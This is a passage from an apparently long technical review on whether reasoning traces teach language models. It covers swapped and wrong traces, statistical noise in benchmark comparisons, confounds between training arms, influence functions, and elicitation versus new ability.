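Here *g(n)* is the number of steps from the start to the cell, and *h(n)* is the number of horizontal and vertical steps from the cell to the goal, ignoring walls. Each time A\* adds a cell to the list or visits one, it records the cell's coordinates and both numbers. The trace is the full log of the search, and the answer is the path that A\* found. A checker can replay a model's log and reject it if, for example, the search goes through a wall or visits a cell that was never on the list.

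Valmeekam and colleagues trained each model on 500,000 mazes. In the swapped arm, each maze came with its own correct path but the search log of another maze. They tested the models on 1,000 mazes of each of five types. Wilson, Kruskal and depth-first mazes have corridors without loops, while the other two types are more like caves. The table gives the percentage of mazes for which a model wrote a legal path to the goal:

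| Training mazes and trace | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard's walk | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson, none | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Wilson, correct | 79.9 | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wilson, swapped | 83.3 | 85.0 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Random walls, correct | 40.8 | 44.6 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Random walls, swapped | 45.8 | 51.0 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

The swapped models never wrote a log that was valid for its maze. They still did about as well as the models trained on correct logs, and far better on the cave-like mazes after training on random walls. When Valmeekam and colleagues repeated the random-wall runs from different starting parameters, the swapped model again led by more than 20 points on both types of cave-like maze. Assigning the logs to mazes in a different random order also made little difference.

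Training on correct logs may have led to worse results partly because the model had to write a long log and relied on it to find the path. Across the five tests, the random-wall model trained on correct logs wrote a log with malformed lines in 31% of its responses, compared with 4% for the swapped model. A model that has learned to read the path off its log is likely to get the path wrong when the log contains errors. The swapped model could not have learned to rely on its log this way, so errors there should have mattered less.

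Mixing the two kinds of trace gave worse results than using either alone. In a smaller experiment with 50,000 Wilson mazes, models trained with a quarter, half and three quarters of the traces swapped solved 64.7%, 61.8% and 60.0% of new Wilson mazes. With all of them swapped, accuracy was at least as high as with none swapped. Valmeekam and colleagues take this as a sign that consistency matters more than correctness. Alternatively, the models trained on mixtures may not have learned whether to rely on their traces, because only some of the traces in their training data were relevant.

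Valmeekam and colleagues then trained the models with reinforcement learning on 10,000 more mazes. The accuracy of the random-wall model trained on correct traces rose from 56.2% to 89.1% on its own type of maze, but the share of its correct answers that had a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The swapped model's accuracy rose from 89.1% to 98.5%, and it still didn't write valid traces. Improving the answers therefore did not require improving the traces, even in the model that started with mostly valid ones.

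### The same test with a pretrained model

The results changed when Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a pretrained model, on 50,000 Wilson mazes, with the logs written out as English sentences:

| Trace | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard's walk | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7 | 98.5 | 78.2 | 61.5 | 0.2 |
| Correct | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 53.4 | 6.0 |
| Swapped | 98.0 | 98.2 | 76.6 | 38.1 | 0.7 |

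They describe these results as largely consistent with those of the small models. The swapped model did improve enormously on the untrained Qwen, which solved about 1% of Wilson mazes, but so did the model trained on paths alone. The swapped model did worse than the model with correct traces on all five types of maze, and worse than the paths-only model on four. As they point out, Qwen may have seen similar mazes in pretraining, in which case it mainly had to learn how to write down the answer.

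### Wrong facts before the right answer

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), a related group, tested question answering in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*. In one dataset, each question comes with a list of facts. For example, one list shows that Morus Hasratyan worked for Haigazian University from 1965 to 1966 and for the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975, and the question is where else he worked while he was at the university. Each question was given a two-part trace that named the type of question and quoted the relevant fact. In the wrong-trace arm, both parts were incorrect, so the trace might quote a job at an air force college in 1959, but the answer was still the museum.

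Accounts of this work differ on whether the wrong traces helped or hurt, because the results depend on the dataset and the model. The 2026 conference version reports these percentages of correct answers:

| Dataset | Student | Correct trace | Wrong trace | No trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp (overlapping dates) | Llama, 1B | 39.6 | 45.6 | 44.7 |
| CoTemp | Qwen3, 1.7B | 52.9 | 63.9 | 60.3 |
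| CoTemp | Llama, 8B | 82.0 | 79.3 | 82.9 |
| MARCO (web searches) | Llama, 1B | 33.7 | 28.9 | 33.4 |
| MARCO | Qwen3, 1.7B | 26.3 | 20.3 | 3.4 |
| bAbI (simple stories) | Llama, 1B | 94.4 | 86.2 | 96.5 |
| bAbI | Qwen3, 1.7B | 94.4 | 95.2 | 97.9 |

Wrong traces clearly beat correct ones only for the two small models on CoTemp. On bAbI they led by three questions out of 376, and in the other four rows correct traces did better. But in six of the seven rows, training without traces worked at least as well as training on correct ones, so there was little benefit for wrong traces to preserve. The exception is Qwen on MARCO, where the score of 3.4 without traces is so far below the smaller Llama's that something else may have gone wrong, such as the format of the answers.

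The corruption may also have been less thorough than it sounds. By the researchers' scoring, the small Llama model trained on wrong facts still quoted the relevant fact for 73.6% of the CoTemp questions. On MARCO, both models picked the relevant passage more often after training on wrong passages than on right ones. Nothing obvious in the wrong traces would teach a model to do this, so these scores may not measure relevance very well.

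Bhambri and colleagues also fine-tuned models on DeepSeek-R1's long traces for CoTemp. These models were generally more accurate than those trained on the short correct traces. However, the 100 people who rated the traces found the short correct ones easiest to follow and DeepSeek-R1's hardest. Readability was therefore a poor guide to which traces would train the better student, although the two kinds also differ greatly in length.

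### Three explanations

Traces could help for at least three reasons. They may teach a procedure, which the student then carries out on new problems. They may teach a form of writing that brings out an ability the student already had. Or they may simply give the student room for useful computation, whatever the words in them mean. Each explanation makes a different prediction about irrelevant traces, and the experiments disagree about those:

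| Task | Student | Correct trace | Irrelevant trace | No trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word problems, 15 operations | From scratch | 98.8 | 19.9 | 24.7 |
| Wilson mazes | From scratch | 79.9 | 83.3 | 10.0 |
| Depth-first mazes | From scratch | 54.0 | 52.6 | 0.0 |
| Wilson mazes | Pretrained | 100.0 | 98.0 | 99.7 |
| Depth-first mazes | Pretrained | 99.3 | 76.6 | 78.2 |
| Competition maths | Pretrained | 66.3 | 44.5 | 49.5 |

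(In the competition maths row, the irrelevant traces are patchworks of steps from many problems, and all three arms keep the worked solutions.)

If room for computation were enough, irrelevant traces should beat no traces wherever a student needs more room. In this table, they do so only for mazes with a student trained from scratch. Those traces may also have helped by teaching general knowledge about mazes, since a log from the wrong maze still shows which coordinates are adjacent and how a search moves from cell to cell. A model trained from scratch has to learn all of this, and it has far less text to learn from if it trains only on paths. A pretrained model has already learned how coordinates work, which may be why Qwen did so well without logs. Training on filler in place of the logs could separate the effect of computation from that of general knowledge, but the maze experiments did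 not include this comparison.

A group that includes many of the same researchers has proposed a version of the computation explanation. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, suggest thinking of a trace as an addition to the prompt, written by the model for itself. For a task *T*, an addition *PA* is useful if

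$$P(\text{correct answer} \mid T + PA) > P(\text{correct answer} \mid T)$$

This condition doesn't require that a person can make sense of *PA*. Kambhampati and colleagues also suggest that students need a consistent pattern from traces. But consistency can't be enough, because the student gained nothing from the swapped word-problem data, which were as consistent as the swapped mazes. Kambhampati and colleagues also cite Li and colleagues' experiments as support, because students tolerated so much wrong arithmetic, but the results for shuffled and replaced steps are evidence against their view.

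The idea that traces bring out an existing ability fits the pretrained students better. It would explain why a few thousand examples and a small change to the parameters were enough. Li and colleagues also let the base model make several attempts at each Olympiad problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was correct. The fine-tuned model's results were similar to the base model's with 2 to 16 attempts. Llama 3.1 8B, which solved fewer than 10% of the problems even with eight attempts, gained little from fine-tuning. In Lippmann and Yang's experiment, the Qwen student trained on GPT-4o's traces solved 46.7% of AIME problems. GPT-4o itself solved only 16.7% with the same prompt, so the student can hardly have copied that ability from it.

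If traces work by bringing out an ability the model already has, they must do so through more than their vocabulary. Student models trained on traces with shuffled or replaced steps wrote plenty of keywords but gained little or nothing over the base model. Traces with wrong answers or random digits still preserve the order in which a solver sets up a problem, tries an approach, checks it and changes course. A student could learn that order without learning any new mathematics. Because the order is a kind of procedure, the explanations based on form and on procedure overlap for pretrained models.

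The word problems are the best evidence that traces can teach a specific procedure, because those students had no earlier ability for the training to bring out. But a procedure helps only a student that can carry it out, which may be why the maze results seem to show otherwise. On depth-first mazes, the pretrained Qwen model wrote a valid log for every correct answer, and it scored 21 points higher when trained on correct traces than when trained without traces. On drunkard's-walk mazes, only 34% of its correct answers had a valid log, and it did worse than the model trained without traces. The small models trained from scratch failed to follow the search more often, and they did no better with correct logs than with swapped ones. The difference between the maze experiments may therefore come as much from how reliably each student could follow the search as from the value of the traces.

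In the word problems, averaging over mostly easy problems hid much of the harm from bad traces. Li and colleagues, Lippmann and Yang, and Bhambri and colleagues mostly tested their students on problems of the same general kind as the training data, where such harm is easier to miss. Their results show signs of the same pattern. Wrong answers in the training data lowered the scores of Lippmann and Yang's Qwen student by 3.2 points on MATH-500 and 20 points on AIME. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the drops were 0.6 and 10 points, although the AIME figures are imprecise.

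## How can a gain be credited to one part of the data?

When two arms score differently, the cause may be the part of the data that researchers changed, something else that changed along with it, or chance. Chance is the easiest to estimate. If a model solves a fraction *p* of *n* problems, its score has a standard error (the typical amount by which it would vary with another set of similar problems) of about

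$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

On a 30-problem contest such as AIME, one problem is worth 3.3 points, and at 40% accuracy the standard error is about 9 points. With 4,096 generated word problems and 83% accuracy, it is about 0.6. For the difference between two arms, the squares of their standard errors add up:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{difference}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2}$$

A difference smaller than two of these standard errors could easily be due to chance. Many published comparisons of damaged and intact traces fail this test:

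| Comparison | Test | Difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact traces or half the digits random (Li and colleagues) | AIME 2024 | 3.3 | 12.5 |
| Correct or wrong answers (Li and colleagues) | AIME 2024 | 10.0 | 12.2 |
| Intact traces or steps from other problems (Li and colleagues) | AIME 2024 | 30.0 | 10.5 |
| Correct or wrong answers, Qwen (Lippmann and Yang) | MATH-500 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
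| Correct or wrong answers, Llama (Lippmann and Yang) | MATH-500 | 16.0 | 3.1 |
| Correct traces or none (Puduppully and colleagues) | 20 operations | 65.3 | 0.8 |
| Correct traces or 10% shuffled (Puduppully and colleagues) | 20 operations | −0.6 | 0.8 |

Li and colleagues cite the 3.3-point drop as a sign that wrong digits hardly matter. But the drop is a single problem, 11 solved instead of 12, so the data would also fit a true loss of 20 points. The word-problem test was large enough to rule out more than a small effect from the mildest shuffling on that model.

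Averaging several tests with equal weight reduces noise less than one might expect, because each problem in a small test counts for more. In Li and colleagues' average of four tests, one AIME problem counts for 0.8 points and one MATH-500 problem for 0.05. The standard error of a difference between two such averages is about 4 points, so the 3.2-point loss from wrong answers could be due to chance. The 10-point loss from fully shuffled steps probably isn't, and the 22-point loss from replaced steps certainly isn't.

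### Repeated attempts and paired comparisons

Reasoning models choose their tokens partly at random, so a model's score can change even when the problems stay the same. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* evaluated nine models 20 times each and reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. (Independent attempts at 30 problems should not vary by much more than 9, so the highest figures may describe the range instead.)

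Averaging several attempts at each problem reduces this variation. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) averaged eight attempts and repeated the evaluation with three random seeds, the numbers that initialize the random choices. An unchanged 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 43.8, 47.5 and 42.9 on AIME 2024. Its average over four contests varied less, from 34.0 to 35.3.

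More attempts cannot make up for having few problems. With *k* attempts at each of *n* problems,

$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{V}{n} + \frac{W}{nk}$$

where *V* measures how much the model's chance of success varies from problem to problem, and *W* how much its result varies between attempts at the same problem. Suppose that accuracy is 40% and *V* and *W* are equal, at 0.12 each. On 30 problems, eight attempts then reduce the standard error from 8.9 to 6.7 points, and no number of attempts can bring it below 6.3. The choice of contest year matters too. According to the *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025), most models do much worse on the AIME problems of 1994 and 2025 than on those of other years.

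Two arms usually take the same test, so a hard set of problems lowers both scores. Researchers can take advantage of this by comparing the arms problem by problem. If only arm A solves *b* of the problems and only arm B solves *c*, then

$$\text{difference} = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \frac{\sqrt{b+c-(b-c)^2/n}}{n}$$

Lippmann and Yang's two Qwen students differ by 16 problems out of 500, or 3.2 points. The averages don't show how many problems only one student solved, so they can't show whether the difference is due to chance. If one student solved 26 problems that the other missed, and missed 10 that the other solved, the standard error would be 1.2 points and the difference would probably be real. If those counts were 66 and 50, the standard error would be 2.1 points and the difference could be chance.

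Pairing helps little when a test is very small. Suppose that Li and colleagues' student trained on correct answers solved the same nine AIME problems as the student trained on wrong answers, plus three more. Even if the two students were equally good, all three disagreements would favour the same student a quarter of the time.

### Two training runs with the same data

These calculations treat the trained models as fixed, but training also involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples. A larger test does not reduce this variation. The variation probably explains most of the ten-point gap between two runs of the same word-problem recipe, because sampling error alone would rarely produce a gap of more than two points.

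*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned models to reason in Greek. With a 35-billion-parameter model, accuracy varied more between runs of the same recipe than between any of the datasets or recipes under comparison. The usual formula for the number of runs needed in each arm is

$$\text{runs per arm} \approx \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

where *σ* is the standard deviation between runs and *δ* is the effect to detect. (The 16 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the 5% significance level.) The researchers estimate that they would need about 11 runs per arm to confirm their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 for an effect of 3.2 points. This fits a standard deviation of about 5 points.

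The style of the traces hardly varied across the three runs with different seeds. Every trace was in Greek, and the average length stayed between 132 and 152 words. Training passed on the language and length of the traces far more reliably than it changed accuracy. A single run may therefore be enough to show that a student has picked up a style, but not that it has gained a few points of accuracy.

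### What has to be equal between arms

*Social Priors* (2026) carefully matched the training in its four experimental arms. The researchers fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model on four sets of synthetic documents, designed to make it expect people to be cooperative, self-serving, focused on their task or antisocial, respectively. Each arm had 1,299 training updates on 42.6 million token positions and was trained three times.

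In an experiment on reasoning traces, differences like these can pass for a skill that the traces taught:

| Difference between the arms | Why it can look like a taught skill |
|---|---|
| Number of examples | The larger dataset covers more topics and wordings |
| Number of tokens | Longer text gives more practice with mathematical language |
| Training steps | One model has had more time to adapt to the task |
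| Tuning effort | Researchers chose the settings to suit one arm and reused them for the other |
| Answer format | The marking program finds more of one model's answers |
| Output limit in the test | One model has room to finish and the other doesn't |

If one model trains on traces and another trains only on answers, their training data can't match in examples, tokens and steps at once. One remedy is to train two answer-only models, one on the same number of examples as the model with traces and the other on the same number of tokens. If the model with traces beats both, neither the number of examples nor the number of tokens alone is a good explanation for the gain.

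Differences in answer format can be large. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, one model reasoned in Greek as intended but left out the requested answer line in 70% of its responses. Adding training examples to correct this reduced the rate to 26%. Suppose a model with these omission rates solves 60% of math problems both before and after the correction, omits the line equally often from right and wrong answers, and gets no credit without it. Its score would rise from 18% to 44%, even though it solves no more problems than before.

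A limit on output length can hide a skill that a model has, or make it appear to have one it lacks. In Li and colleagues' comparison of long and short solutions, the student trained on long solutions averaged about 15,900 tokens per AIME problem, and the student trained on short ones averaged about 700. A limit of 8,000 tokens would cut off many of the long attempts but not the short ones. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of length, because the short solutions came from a published maths dataset rather than from the teacher that wrote the long traces.

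### When the score rewards the trace itself

A test can favour one arm of a comparison by checking for text that the other arm never learned to write. Wang, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *A unified framework for interpretable elevator fault diagnosis and predictive maintenance*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions about lift faults. GPT-4o wrote the training answers from 11 technical sources. Each answer names its source, analyses the fault and then gives a conclusion.

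Wang and colleagues trained another model with the reasoning steps removed from the answers. Its BLEU-4 score was 0.0041, compared with 0.3030 for the full model. BLEU measures word overlap with a reference text:

$$\text{BLEU-4} = \min\!\left(1,\, e^{\,1-r/c}\right)\,(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}$$

*pₙ* is the share of *n*-word sequences in the response that also occur in the reference. *c* is the length of the response, and *r* is the length of the reference. The factor before the bracket lowers the score of short responses.

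The 96 test questions came from the same dataset as the training questions, and according to the paper, their reference answers include the source and the analysis. The model trained without reasoning therefore lost points for leaving out text it was trained to leave out. Suppose a reference has 130 words, the last 20 of which are the conclusion, and a model writes exactly those 20 words. Every word sequence matches, so the bracket equals 1, but the length factor is e^(1−6.5), or 0.0041. With these invented lengths, a perfect conclusion would get the same score as the model trained without reasoning.

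That model's conclusions may still have been worse. ROUGE-L, another measure of overlap, fell from 0.64 to 0.05, which is lower than the perfect conclusion in this example would score. Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4o mark the responses out of 5, and the mark fell from 3.14 to 1.73. The three-part format counts for 20% of that mark, so it can explain at most one point of the 1.41-point drop. Another 40% depends on whether the answer reflects the company's manuals, and that criterion may also favour responses that name their source. A fairer test would remove the source and analysis from every response and check whether the remaining diagnosis is correct.

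The two measures also rank models differently elsewhere in the study. DeepSeek-R1, without fine-tuning, had less than half GPT-4o's BLEU score (0.023 versus 0.054) but a higher score from the judge (2.63 versus 2.29).

Another ablation removed the questions that GPT-4o had rewritten in the style of a novice, an expert or someone typing in a hurry. Scores fell, but this also removed about three quarters of the training examples, so the drop may come from having less data. Wang and colleagues estimated the uncertainty of their main scores by resampling the test questions 1,000 times. They fine-tuned the model only once for those scores, so their error bars leave out variation between training runs.

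### Parts of the data that overlap or depend on each other

Even with perfect measurements, the credit due to one part of a dataset can depend on what else is in it. Suppose that a developer can add worked solutions (*A*), hard problems (*B*) or both to a basic dataset, and that the scores come out in one of two ways:

| | Neither | *A* only | *B* only | Both | Gain from adding *A* to the basic data | Loss from removing *A* from the full data |
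|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They overlap | 40 | 50 | 50 | 52 | 10 | 2 |
| They depend on each other | 40 | 40 | 40 | 55 | 0 | 15 |

In the overlapping case, the solutions and the hard problems teach much the same thing, so removing either one costs little and both look unimportant. In the other case, neither helps alone. Removing either one loses the whole 15-point gain, so crediting each with its removal loss would give out 30 points for a gain of 15. The interaction is

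$$I = S(A,B) - S(A) - S(B) + S(\text{neither})$$

which is −8 in the overlapping case and +15 in the dependent one. Researchers can average the two estimates of *A*'s contribution, giving 6 and 7.5 points, but the average says nothing about what will happen if a developer removes *A*. Testing every combination takes 4 arms for two components and 1,024 for ten, which is why projects like OpenThoughts vary one step at a time and risk missing combinations that only work together.

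In the elevator study, the losses from removing each component add up to much more than the full dataset's gain. Removing the reasoning from the training data lowered the score by 1.41 points on the judge's 5-point scale, and removing the rewritten questions lowered it by 0.91, for a total of 2.32. But the model trained on the full dataset scored only about 0.6 points higher than Qwen without fine-tuning, which scored 2.55. Both models trained on reduced datasets scored below that baseline. Training a model on data with neither component would show how much of the discrepancy comes from interaction between the components and how much from harm done by fine-tuning itself.

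### Estimating the effect of each example without retraining

Ablations can test a handful of components, but not each of a million documents. Influence functions estimate what would happen to a model if one training example counted slightly more or less, without training it again. The estimated influence of a document *x* is

$$I(x) = -\,\nabla f(\theta)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla L(x,\theta)$$

Here *θ* stands for the model's parameters and *f* is the quantity of interest, such as the log-probability of a correct answer. The gradient ∇*L* measures how the document's training loss (its prediction error) changes with each parameter, and ∇*f* measures the same for *f*. The Hessian *H* measures how sharply the total training loss curves in each direction, and so how strongly the rest of the data limits how far the parameters can change. A positive score means giving the document more weight should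 make the answer more likely.

For example, suppose a model with one parameter learns the average of 2, 4, 4 and 10, which is 5, by minimising half the squared error. The influence of the 10 on the parameter is 10 − 5 = 5. Removing the 10 lowers its weight from a quarter to zero, so the estimated change is −1.25, which gives 3.75. The true average without the 10 is 3.33. The estimated change is in the right direction but too small, because it extrapolates from a tiny change in weight to complete removal. With thousands of examples, the error in this model would be negligible.

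The approximations are much rougher for a language model. With 7 billion parameters, *H* would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so researchers estimate it by treating the layers as independent. They often include only the parts of each layer that process tokens separately and leave out attention, which combines information from different tokens. The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which is rarely true. It works only for quantities that change smoothly, so researchers use the probability of an answer instead of accuracy.

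The correction for curvature may not always be worth computing. *Concept Influence*, from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, found that simpler estimates without it can match or beat standard influence functions and run more than 20 times faster, although they do worse in some conditions.

### Procedural knowledge in pretraining data

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) was an early large study of how pretraining documents influence reasoning. The researchers scored 5 million documents for their influence on two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. For each model, they used 40 factual questions and 40 simple maths problems, such as calculating (7 − 4) × 7 or finding the slope of a line.

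For the factual questions, the answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. The answers to the maths problems almost never appeared there, even when they were elsewhere in the 5 million documents. A document that influenced one slope problem tended to influence the others, and the top documents often showed how to calculate a slope in code or mathematical notation. Ruis and colleagues concluded that the models had learned procedures from many documents rather than looking up stored answers. But problems of the same type also share wording and layout, which could explain part of the correlation.

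The researchers tested the scoring method by removing influential examples from a fine-tuning dataset and retraining the model. Accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number of examples at random, and more than when they chose examples by gradient similarity alone. They did not repeat pretraining without the documents on slopes, so the conclusion about those documents rests on the scores.

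A later study, *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025), applied influence functions to fine-tuning data for maths and code and found that exploratory passages in long traces had a consistently positive influence. But Hwang and colleagues removed the middle of each trace, including dead ends, without lowering accuracy. Both results can be right, since the models and data differ, but a positive influence score doesn't establish that a student model needs the passage.

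### Tracing social reasoning in Olmo

Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, a team led from Georgia Tech, tried to find out which kinds of text support an Olmo model's ability to reason about people. In *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?* (2026), they considered scores for single documents too unreliable to interpret, so they sorted web documents into 24 topics and 24 formats, sampled up to 10,000 from each of the 576 combinations and averaged the scores within each. The sample had 5.68 million documents, out of about 1.26 billion. The method requires a model whose training data are public, according to *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (August 2026), an account by Ai2, the institute that makes Olmo.

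The team used four tests. SocialIQA asks about everyday social situations, ARC-Challenge tests scientific reasoning, and two sets of exam questions cover social science and science and technology, respectively. The pattern of influence for SocialIQA correlated only weakly with the patterns for the other three tests, at 0.06 to 0.22, while those three correlated with each other at 0.76 to 0.86. Literature, social life and question-and-answer pages helped with SocialIQA, while documentation and academic writing helped with the other tests.

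To check this, Matlin and colleagues used unlearning, which is further training designed to make a model forget chosen documents. HCAI-Lab's *Capabilibara* (2026), the project's data page, describes the comparison. For each topic, one arm forgot the 200 documents with the highest influence scores and the other forgot 1,000 random documents from the same topic, with three runs of each. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, the conference version, give the median extra loss from forgetting the influential documents:

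| Test | Extra loss (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 1.60 | 1.3 to 2.2 |
| Science and technology knowledge | 0.20 | −0.03 to 0.55 |
| Social science knowledge | 0.17 | −0.18 to 0.42 |
| ARC-Challenge | −0.26 | −0.43 to −0.09 |

The scores therefore picked out useful documents for social reasoning, but not clearly for either kind of knowledge. For scientific reasoning, forgetting the supposedly influential documents did slightly less damage than forgetting random ones.

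Unlearning is also a weaker test than training a new model without the documents, because it pushes a finished model away from certain text and may damage abilities that never depended on that text. The averages describe a typical document in each category, not the category's total contribution to training. The largest category has more than 100,000 times as many documents as the smallest, so a small category with a very high average may have contributed little overall. Ai2 warns against turning the results into a simple recipe such as adding more literature.

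### Why high scores still need a training run

An influence score estimates the effect of one document while all the others stay in place, so it can miss overlap, like a single ablation. If 100 documents teach the same step, each may score near zero because the other 99 would make up for its absence. The sum of the scores can then greatly underestimate the loss from deleting all 100. The scores also can't measure what a model would learn from replacement text, which mattered in Google DeepMind's experiments on Gemini.

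Researchers can determine whether a high-scoring group of training data matters by retraining without it several times and comparing the results with runs that leave out a random group of the same size. Ruis and colleagues' scores passed a similar test on fine-tuning data, but most of Rosser and Lee's targeted deletions, including some based on influence estimates, did not.

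## Did training add an ability or bring out one already there?

A trained model can beat a well-matched control on problems it has never seen without having gained a new ability. Suppose a base model solves a type of geometry problem in one attempt out of 50, and after training it succeeds in 30 out of 50. The gain is real and useful, but the base model could already write such solutions, and training made it do so more often. This is called elicitation, which means bringing out an ability the model already had but seldom showed. Training may instead add an ability the base model lacked.

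Comparing two arms doesn't show whether training added an ability or brought out one already there, because both arms start from the same base model. Researchers have to test how much the base model can do under the most favorable conditions.

### Fair baselines for the base model

The easiest way to check is to put three or four solved problems in the base model's prompt, to show what kind of answer to give and where to put it. If the base model then does as well as the trained model, the ability was already there.

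Leaving examples out of the prompt can make the gain from training look larger. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave base and trained models the same prompt without examples, so that examples could not influence the comparison. Their paper, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, notes that base models often respond to such prompts with badly formatted or nonsensical text. Their 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model solved 34.5% of MATH-500 problems on a single attempt, and 74.4% after reinforcement learning. Part of that gap may be due to formatting.

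Researchers can also train the base model on a small amount of unrelated text in the same format, such as history questions with a trace and a marked answer line. If the model's maths score rises, the mathematics in the curated data can't be the reason. In Gudibande and colleagues' similar experiment on summarisation, training on general conversations produced nearly as large a gain as training on summaries.

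The most common baseline is to let the base model try each problem many times.

### How pass@k works

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* sampled attempts at a problem is correct. To estimate it, researchers sample *n* attempts, where *n* is at least *k*, and count the number *c* that are correct. The estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of sets of *k* attempts that contain no correct attempt. If one of four attempts is correct, three of the six possible pairs leave it out, so pass@2 is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5. This estimate varies less than one made by running *k* attempts once and checking whether any succeeded. The score for a whole test is the average over its problems.

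Here is an invented test of ten problems, with 200 attempts at each:

| | Correct attempts per problem, before → after | pass@1 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight problems | 20 → 120 | 10% → 60% | 100% → 100% |
| Two problems | 0 → 0 | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Whole test | | 8% → 48% | 80% → 80% |

Before training, 20 of the model's 200 attempts at one of the eight problems were correct. If 100 of those attempts were chosen at random, the chance that none would be correct is about one in three million. Training made the model six times as likely to succeed on a single attempt, but it can solve the same eight problems as before.

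A model that is worse on a single attempt can score higher on pass@k. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three problems. One model solves two of them with probability 0.9 and the third with probability 0.003, while a second model solves each with probability 0.5. On a single attempt, the first model averages 60% and the second 50%. With 256 attempts, the first averages 85% and the second 100%.

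### Lucky guesses and rare abilities

The more attempts a model gets, the more likely it is to reach a correct answer by luck. Yue and colleagues used up to 1,024 attempts on AIME problems, whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random 1,024 times would have a 64% chance (1 − 0.999^1,024) of getting any one problem right at least once.

They therefore read the traces behind correct answers to the hardest problems each model had solved. On school arithmetic, 24 of the base model's 25 hardest problems had at least one correct trace. On AIME 2024, five of six did, leaving out one unclear case. But even careful readers can miss errors. One of the two AIME traces they print as correct adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and later uses 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, and the trace ends with the right answer, 73. Programming tests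 are a better check, because a program is very unlikely to pass all its tests by luck. The results there followed the same pattern.

Pass@k can also miss abilities that rarely produce a correct answer. Kim and colleagues calculate that if all 256 attempts fail, the chance of success is below 1.2% with 95% confidence, but it may not be zero. A base model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts would need about 30,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of solving it at least once. But with unlimited attempts, a model would eventually write almost any text, including proofs it has no real ability to find. Whether a base model "can" solve a problem therefore depends on the success rate chosen as a cut-off. Kim and colleagues set theirs between one in 100 and one in 1,000.

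A pass@k score also doesn't show how a model solves problems. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. They sorted the solutions by structure and found that models learned to split a calculation into two equal parts before they learned long, lopsided chains.

### A thousand examples

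The best-known early argument that training brings out existing abilities comes from LIMA, a 2023 paper by Zhou and colleagues. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter Llama model on only 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and responses, and it became a capable assistant. They proposed the "superficial alignment" hypothesis that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it which style and format to use. Their evidence was mostly about conversation, not hard reasoning.

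Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues extended the argument to competition mathematics in *s1* (2025). They chose 1,000 questions for difficulty, diversity and quality, paired them with reasoning traces, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on them. The fine-tuned model solved 50% of AIME 2024, while Li and colleagues had measured 16.7% for the base model. When the researchers kept the model from stopping by adding the word "Wait", it reached 57%, a gain of only two problems. The traces originally came from Google's Gemini, but a later version used traces from DeepSeek-R1, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026). *LIMO* (2025) made a similar case with fewer than a thousand examples.

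*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) takes the s1 result to mean that reasoning ability is latent in pretrained models. That is plausible, but a small dataset doesn't prove it. A thousand long traces can run to millions of tokens, and even a short text can teach something new, such as the rules of an invented game. Li and colleagues provide better evidence. Their Qwen base model could match its fine-tuned version when it had several attempts at each problem.

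### Training a model on its own unprompted text

If a model improves after training on text it wrote itself, the ability can't have come from a teacher. In *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this without questions, worked solutions or selection for quality. They gave a base model only the marker that opens a text, let it write whatever came next and collected about 5 million tokens. After removing passages that overlapped with test questions, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on this text for 40 passes. As a control, they trained on the same amount of ordinary public text.

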